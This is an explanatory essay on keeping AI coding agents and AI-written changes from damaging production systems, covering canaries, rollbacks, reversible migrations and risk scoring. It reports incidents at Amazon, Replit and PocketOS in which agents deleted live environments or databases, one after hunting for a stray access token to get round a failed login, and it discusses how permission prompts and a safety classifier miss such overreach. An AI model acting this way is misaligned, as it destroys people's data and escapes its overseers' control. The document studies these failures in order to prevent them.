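In its published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning the set of permissions the engineer was using. It called the interruption brief and said no customers had contacted the company about it. The reply doesn't give the length of the outage and, as TechTarget points out, neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted a live environment, so both details rest on anonymous sources. However, Amazon firmly denied other parts of the story and could have denied the deletion too.

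*Financial Times* sources said that another Amazon AI tool had recently been involved in a second outage, and a senior employee called the two incidents "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud division "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to accept that the event occurred but disputes which part of the business it affected.

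Amazon's statements also don't explain how the agent got permission to act. If Kiro asks for authorization by default, as the company says, either somebody had changed that setting or an engineer approved the command. The obvious remedy for a changed setting is to turn it back on, but if an engineer approved the deletion, Amazon would need a better check than the prompt.

### Could any tool or person have done the same?

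Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is correct about permissions, since a person with that role could have deleted the environment, and no tool could have done it without sufficient permissions. Fixing the permissions first also makes sense because it protects against careless engineers and intruders as well as agents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

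But permissions determine only what a mistake can damage and, to some extent, whether anything stops it, not how likely the mistake is. An ordinary script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if its author had included that step. A person could have chosen to delete it, but most engineers know that customers are using a live service and would hesitate. An agent can choose a drastic step that nobody planned and carry it out before anyone objects.

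Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may be right, but it published no counts of mistakes by engineers and agents, so outsiders can't check. Even at the same error rate, agents can cause more damage if they act more often. Suppose engineers make 500 repairs a year on live systems and destroy something important in one of every 10,000. The company can expect one such disaster every 20 years. If agents make 10,000 repairs a year at the same error rate, it can expect one every year.

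Amazon's response fits its argument fairly well, because mandatory peer review for production access reduces the chance that a wrong action takes effect, whoever proposes it. However, The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If one agent can approve another's command, the rule may add much less protection than it seems to.

User error and AI error could both have contributed to the incident, though Amazon described it as "user error, not AI error." If the *Financial Times*' sources are right, the agent chose to make a deletion that the permissions allowed.

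### Lost databases

Amazon's customers lost access to a service for some hours, but other companies have lost data. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which offers AI tools for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when a team forbids changes. Al Hasan and Biswas cite this as a case of an agent running unauthorized commands. The agent could still delete the database, so the freeze was evidently an instruction with no technical barrier to enforce it.

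A better-documented case comes from PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

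The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a password or key didn't work where it expected. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it searched for an access token, a key that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

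The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command removed both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but the lost data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. A model can produce a convincing explanation without a reliable record of why it acted, so the confession is poor evidence of the cause. The account of the token and the backups is more useful because it could be checked against the hosting company's records.

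The PocketOS incident is a good test of Amazon's argument. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. He criticized the missing confirmation step, the location of the backups and the token's broad permissions. Each of these would also have been dangerous with a careless engineer.

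But an engineer would have had to search an unrelated file for a key, use it for something it wasn't meant for, and delete a volume without checking what was on it. Most would have asked a colleague about the password instead. The weak setup explains why the mistake did so much damage, but not why the agent looked for a way around a failed login. It's also risky to assume that an agent working in staging can't affect production, because it can if it finds a key that works there.

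Later reports describe similar losses with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 treated a live environment as a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a TV show. Like the user reports, these stories can't show how common such losses are, but they suggest that better models haven't made broad permissions safe.

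### When direct application is worth the risk

The best reason to let an agent act directly is that waiting for a person can also be expensive. Suppose an outage costs the shop $100 a minute and an agent has found a command that should end it. If an engineer needs ten minutes to read the command and check it against the live system, the delay costs the shop $1,000.

With the earlier figures, the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the engineer's check stops 80% of wrong commands. On average, the check therefore prevents 0.8% of the damage that a wrong command would do, so it is worth $1,000 only if that damage would exceed $125,000. Wrongly restarting one of 20 servers would do far less damage, so the agent should go ahead without the check. Wrongly deleting customer records could easily cost more than $125,000, so the agent should wait for the engineer.

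The result depends heavily on the agent's error rate, which may be higher than usual during an outage because the documentation may be wrong and the monitoring may have failed. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking a command is worthwhile when a wrong one would cause more than $12,500 in damage. But if the only engineer is asleep and needs 40 minutes to start work and check the command, the delay costs $4,000 and the threshold rises to $50,000.

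A team can often get much of the speed without letting the agent change anything. Engineers may spend most of an outage looking for the cause, as Microsoft's did in November 2026, when they had to gather data from separate systems. An agent with read-only access can quickly search logs and compare settings, then propose one command for a person to approve. It could still expose private data or overload a database that is already under strain, but it couldn't delete anything.

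Sometimes the agent has to change something to find the cause, as Claude did with the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. The jobs were already failing, so a wrong attempt would probably have done little harm. That makes the case a good example of where an agent can apply changes directly. It is weak evidence of how much this helps, because the time saved is Anthropic's own estimate and a single success doesn't show how often such repairs fail. A proper comparison would assign similar incidents to agents and engineers at random, and record the repair time and any new damage.

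Agents may also avoid slips that people make when they repeat the same work. Suppose a repair takes 12 steps on each of 20 servers. A tired engineer who gets one step in 200 wrong has about a 70% chance of making at least one slip in those 240 steps. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can check the result on each server before continuing. However, if its plan for the repair is wrong, it may repeat the mistake on all 20 servers.

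For a familiar repair, an ordinary script has most of the same advantages as an agent. A person can review the script once and test it in staging, and it will run the same steps every time. The agent could still write the script or decide when to run it. Letting the agent choose its own commands makes more sense for unfamiliar problems, but its error rate is also hardest to predict on those problems.

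## Limiting the damage of what gets through

A team can decide what an agent can access and make sure the team can repair whatever the agent breaks, even though no one can predict how often the agent will choose a wrong command on an unfamiliar problem. The same approach works for ordinary releases, because some faults will get past every test and reviewer.

### One database change under five controls

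Suppose again that the shop's live database holds 440 of a possible 500 gigabytes and grows by 10 a week, so it will be full in six weeks. An engineer asks an agent to solve the problem.

The team first gives the agent its own account, with its own keys and narrow permissions. Guidance from AWS lists reusing people's credentials for agents as a common mistake, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether a person or an agent did something. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that American and Australian cyber security agencies also recommend distinct identities for agents. In the shop, the agent's account lets it see how large each table is and which programs read it, but not customers' addresses. The engineer's broader permissions then don't matter unless the agent finds other keys. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database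 found a key in an unrelated file, so the team should also clear stray keys from the machine where its agent runs.

The agent's account is read-only by default. AWS describes rules that let an agent read stored files but block it from deleting them. Read access alone can prevent a mistake. The agent notices 40 gigabytes of old refunds that no code in the repository uses, but the live database's records show that the accounts department's program reads them every midnight. The agent also finds a 60-gigabyte copy of the orders table from before an upgrade two years ago. No program has read the copy for 90 days, so the agent proposes removing it.

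Next, the agent writes a plan that names the database and lists the commands, the expected result, the conditions for stopping and the way to undo each step. Once the engineer approves the plan, a separate program runs exactly those commands, because the agent might try something else if one failed. The program can compare digital fingerprints of the approved text and the text it is about to run, and stop if even one character differs. The live system may have changed since the approval, so the program checks again that nothing has read the table.

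Under the plan, the team renames the table, waits 35 days and then deletes it. If a forgotten program needs the table at the end of the month, it will fail with an error, and the team can restore the old name in seconds. Renaming doesn't free the space, but the team has 42 days to do so.

Only the deletion is irreversible, so a second person, the database administrator, must approve it. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule at ING, a Dutch bank, where at least two independent reviewers approve every change. The shop can save time by requiring a second person's approval only for steps it can't undo, but a second agent shouldn't count as that person. The cyber security agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

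Finally, the team keeps backups in a separate account that the agent can't access, with a minimum storage period during which nobody can delete them. That period must be longer than the time it takes to notice a loss. If a table is used only for the yearly accounts, 30 days of backups may not go back far enough. More frequent backups also reduce the loss. With one every 15 minutes, the shop in the earlier example would lose at most about 520 orders instead of 31,000. The team should also restore a backup regularly to confirm that it works.

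A team whose agents can already change production should start with the backups, which help even without any other controls. For urgent repairs, the team can approve a few reversible commands in advance, such as restarting a single server. The Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2026) advises organizations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

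Having the agent ask before every command may not help much, because people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rates alone don't prove carelessness, but they do show that people get little practice at refusing. If a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about every ten working days.

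To test people's attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers each work on a coding task and, during each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers protecting a live system may well be more careful than testers who weren't working on their own projects, but their attention would probably decline too.

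Many users also avoid the permission prompts. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Anthropic now replaces most permission prompts with a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether a command may run. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check. For other actions, a fast first check flags suspicious ones, and a slower second check examines those. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow something dangerous.

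The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Human approval would have added little, because the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. In an earlier test, the classifier blocked just 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic sells the tool and ran or commissioned these tests.

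In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so it had no way to detect that the accounts program reads the old refunds. If an engineer had told the agent to delete that table, the classifier would probably have allowed it. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production.

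People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans people catch. But a plan with 30 commands requires one decision instead of 30, and the reviewer can see what the commands do together. It therefore makes sense to use a classifier for routine commands and have people review plans and irreversible steps.

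### Feature switches and canary releases

Most AI-written changes reach production through a release, and a team can limit the damage by giving the new code to only a few users at first. A *feature switch* is a setting that turns new code on or off without another release. The shop can release its store-credit code switched off, then turn it on for employees, and then for 1% of customers. If something goes wrong, someone can turn it off in seconds without undoing the other changes in the release.

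Paraspatki and colleagues report that a code author at Meta can clear a high-risk warning either by getting an expert's approval or by adding a safe way to undo the change, such as a switch that turns off the new code. The old code has to keep working until the team trusts the new code, so the tests must cover both. The team should then remove the switch, because each one left behind doubles the number of possible combinations of settings. Like a rollback, turning off the new code can't undo harm it has already done.

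Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing a canary release with a control group of servers that run the old version at the same time. Comparing today's errors with yesterday's is less reliable, because customers behave differently on a Monday than on a Sunday. This comparison with a control group can still mislead, since a server that has just started may use memory differently from one that has run for weeks. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, therefore starts fresh servers with the old version for the comparison.

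The team must measure the two groups separately. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is therefore 1%, which the team could easily mistake for normal variation.

### How long a canary takes to find a fault

Suppose the canary gets 10,000 requests an hour and the old version fails on 0.1% of requests. A healthy canary should then have about 10 errors an hour. If the new version fails on 0.3%, the canary will have about 30. A healthy canary would have 30 or more errors by chance only about once in four million hours, so an hour of traffic is enough to detect this fault.

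The team still needs a threshold for rolling back. If it chooses 20 errors, it will catch this fault in the first hour about 98% of the time and stop a healthy release about once in 290 hours. Every extra measurement makes a false alarm more likely. With 12 independent measurements that each have the same false-alarm rate, about 4% of healthy hour-long releases would fail at least one check. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measurements.

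Rare faults take much longer to appear. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a canary handling 10,000 requests an hour will encounter it once every ten hours on average, and must run for about 30 hours to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. By then the canary will also have had about 300 ordinary errors, so nobody will notice one more unless the monitoring sorts errors by type. If the canary receives 5% of the traffic, a full release would expose about two customers an hour to the fault. That may be tolerable if the fault leaves out a picture, but not if it charges a customer twice.

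Small companies need more time to test a canary. If a company gets 1,000 requests an hour and sends 5% of them to the canary, it needs 200 hours, more than eight days, to collect the 10,000 requests that the larger company collects in one hour. Sending half the traffic to the canary cuts this to 20 hours. A small rise in errors affects about the same number of customers either way, because the team needs the same number of canary requests to notice it. But if the new version fails on every request, the smaller canary does much less harm. A small company can therefore start with 5% to catch crashes, then move to 50% to look for subtler faults.

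The number of changes is also a problem. Google advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping ones can confuse the results. A team with 90 changes a day and one-hour canaries has room for only 24 releases a day, so each must contain about four changes. When a release fails, somebody has to work out which change caused it. Feature switches help because the team can turn the changes off one at a time.

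### Automatic rollback

A person may need many minutes to notice an alarm, find the release that caused it and undo it. At CloudKitchens, this could take over an hour. The company now rolls back releases automatically when its most reliable checks fail. Less proven checks alert an engineer instead, and new ones only record what they would have done. This lets the team learn how often a check is wrong before allowing it to stop a release.

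Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Many, though not all, could have harmed users. The count is approximate because an AI model does most of the sorting into real faults and false alarms. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

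False alarms can ruin such a system, because engineers begin to ignore or delete the checks. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Meta measured how often each check was right and let engineers try new settings on 30 days of past data. Most owners never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults helped more than improving individual checks. A small team should begin with a few good default checks, such as those for crashes, failed requests and response times.

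Rollback works only if the old version can still run. The most common obstacle is probably a changed database. The team should practice rollbacks, keep the previous version ready, and restore the old configuration along with the old code.

### Changing a database in reversible stages

Suppose the shop stores refund amounts in euros and wants to store them in cents. If it converts the column in one step, a €20 refund is stored as 2,000. Any program that still reads the column as euros, including the old version after a rollback, may pay the customer €2,000. During a canary release, the old and new versions run side by side, so one of them would misread the amounts whichever unit the column used.

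The safer method adds a second column and moves to it gradually:

| Stage | What the team does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column for cents | Remove the column |
| 2 | Save new refunds in both columns, but read only euros | Stop saving cents |
| 3 | Convert the old records in small batches and compare the columns | Clear the new column and start again |
| 4 | Read cents, but keep saving both | Read euros again |
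| 5 | Stop saving euros once no program reads them | Recalculate the missing euros from the cents |
| 6 | Delete the euro column | Restore a backup |

Each stage is a separate release, and the team waits long enough between releases to find problems. Before stage 5, the team has to check programs outside the repository, such as the midnight export. An AI tool can write all six changes in minutes, which may tempt a team to release them together. The release system should enforce the waits because they provide the protection.

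A canary may not reveal a database change that breaks the old version. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which the canary had fewer errors than the control group because only the new version could read the new data format, so the comparison favored the harmful release. *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) describes a Google system that likewise checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether either is healthy. A team should therefore also set absolute limits, such as a minimum share of orders that customers complete. CloudKitchens now tracks its most important operations from start to finish across all the services involved.

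### What a canary misses

Some faults escape even a well-designed canary because they don't cause errors while it runs:

| Fault | Example from the shop | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow data corruption | The code rounds each partial refund down by a cent. | A nightly comparison of the shop's totals with the payment service's |
| A fault triggered by a date | Store credit expires after a year, but the code fails on February 29. | Tests that run with the clock set to awkward dates |
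| A fault that needs full load | Each server opens 20 database connections, and the sixth updated server exceeds the limit. | A load test, and a calculation of what all the servers will use |
| Rising cost | The code pays for an address check on every item instead of every order. | A count of paid requests per order |

Whether a canary reveals a problem depends on what is measured. In the cost example, the extra checks cost the shop $1,000 a day, but a 5% canary that runs for an hour would add only about $2 to the bill, which nobody would notice. The number of checks per order, however, would immediately rise from one to three.

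To catch faults that depend on load, the team can increase the new version's share of traffic in steps and pause at each one during busy hours. Google warns that a release at a quiet time is unlikely to expose performance problems. Stepped increases take time, and they can't reproduce the load of a sale that happens once a year. If the canary and the control group use the same database, the canary can also slow both down, and comparing them may then show no difference.

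### Scoring the risk of a change before release

Longer canaries and extra approvals cost time, so companies want to know which changes need them. Asking the author is unreliable. *SENTRY* (2026) reports that many major incidents at financial institutions came from changes that had been rated low risk, and blames the questionnaires in which people assess their own changes. Several companies have instead trained statistical or AI models on past incidents:

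| Study | Where | Changes that cause incidents | How well the score works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Meta | About 0.2% | The riskiest 10% of changes include over 40% of those that cause outages |
| Kurup and colleagues | Amazon Prime Video | About 5% | It flags 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its flags are right |
| Kapel and colleagues | ING | 2.4% | Only 2% to 5% of its flags are right |

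The studies define incidents differently, so the middle column doesn't show that Meta's engineers are more careful than Amazon's.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, an earlier paper from Meta, notes that holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of the outages. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, report a score that catches about four times as many as this baseline. But because outages are rare, only about one in 125 of the changes the score flags would cause one.

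Engineers will soon ignore such warnings unless they know what to look for. Liu and colleagues therefore highlighted the two blocks of code that the model had weighted most heavily. In 54% of cases, these blocks covered the lines that caused the outage, while making up about 26% of the changed lines. That is roughly twice the rate expected by chance, so a reviewer can start with the highlighted code but should also check the rest.

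The Prime Video result looks far better. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) also found that code complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of changed lines. But the study included only 149 risky changes, and it mixed older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on, which a model in daily use can't do. The company planned to try the score during live events without letting it affect releases, which should give a more realistic result.

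Kapel and colleagues tested their models on the two months that followed the training data, which is closer to real use. The model that ranked changes best would rate a dangerous change above a safe one about 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the bank's existing rules and 50% for guessing. The researchers prefer another model for its 91% "weighted recall", but this figure also counts harmless changes, which make up nearly all the data. Only about 2% of that model's flags were right, roughly what picking changes at random would achieve. They sensibly recommend using the scores to rank changes for closer attention rather than to make yes-or-no decisions.

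Meta (2025) says its risk score has allowed it to end major code freezes, so most engineers can keep releasing while the riskiest changes wait. A smaller company is unlikely to have enough incidents to train a model. It can instead score changes with the five-question scheme used to decide which ones a person must read, and give high-scoring changes a feature switch and a longer canary in addition to the review.

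### Turning failures into tests and rules

After an incident, the team needs to know which change caused it and where that change came from. The record for each release should therefore include the name of the AI tool, which the team already needs to measure the tool's failure rate, as well as the model version, the identity the tool used, the plan, and everyone who approved the plan. The team can then find other changes that the same tool made with the same instructions. It can also spot problems with the approvals, for example if the engineer who approved a harmful plan had approved 60 others that day.

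The records are much more useful if the team keeps them in a fixed format. At Prime Video, engineers had to link each incident report to the responsible change, but teams wrote their reports differently, so Kurup and colleagues needed an AI model to extract the links and experts to check them. ING's incident form has a separate field for the change that caused the problem.

Such records can also determine how much freedom an agent gets. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta keeps a separate history for each set of instructions for an AI tool. If one set has led to many reverts, its changes are no longer approved automatically, even if identical code from another set still is.

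The team should then turn the cause into a test or a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's memory:

| Incident | Easily forgotten response | Lasting response |
|---|---|---|
| A payment retry charged customers twice | Remind reviewers about retries | A test in which the payment service charges the card and its answer gets lost |
| An agent deleted a table that another program needed | Tell the agent to be more careful | An agent account that can't delete tables |
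| The servers used up the database connections | Add a warning to the team's wiki | An automatic check that multiplies servers by connections before each release |

Anthropic did something similar with its own log of agents' mistakes. In one case, an agent asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) deleted some on the shared server. In another, an agent whose login failed searched for other keys. The classifier now has rules meant to block both.

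A new rule can cause problems, so the team should first test it on past releases, as Meta's engineers do with their checks. An alarm that would have caught last month's incident but also stopped 40 harmless releases needs a better threshold. The team should also review old rules periodically, because a connection limit set for 20 servers may be wrong after the shop moves to a larger database.
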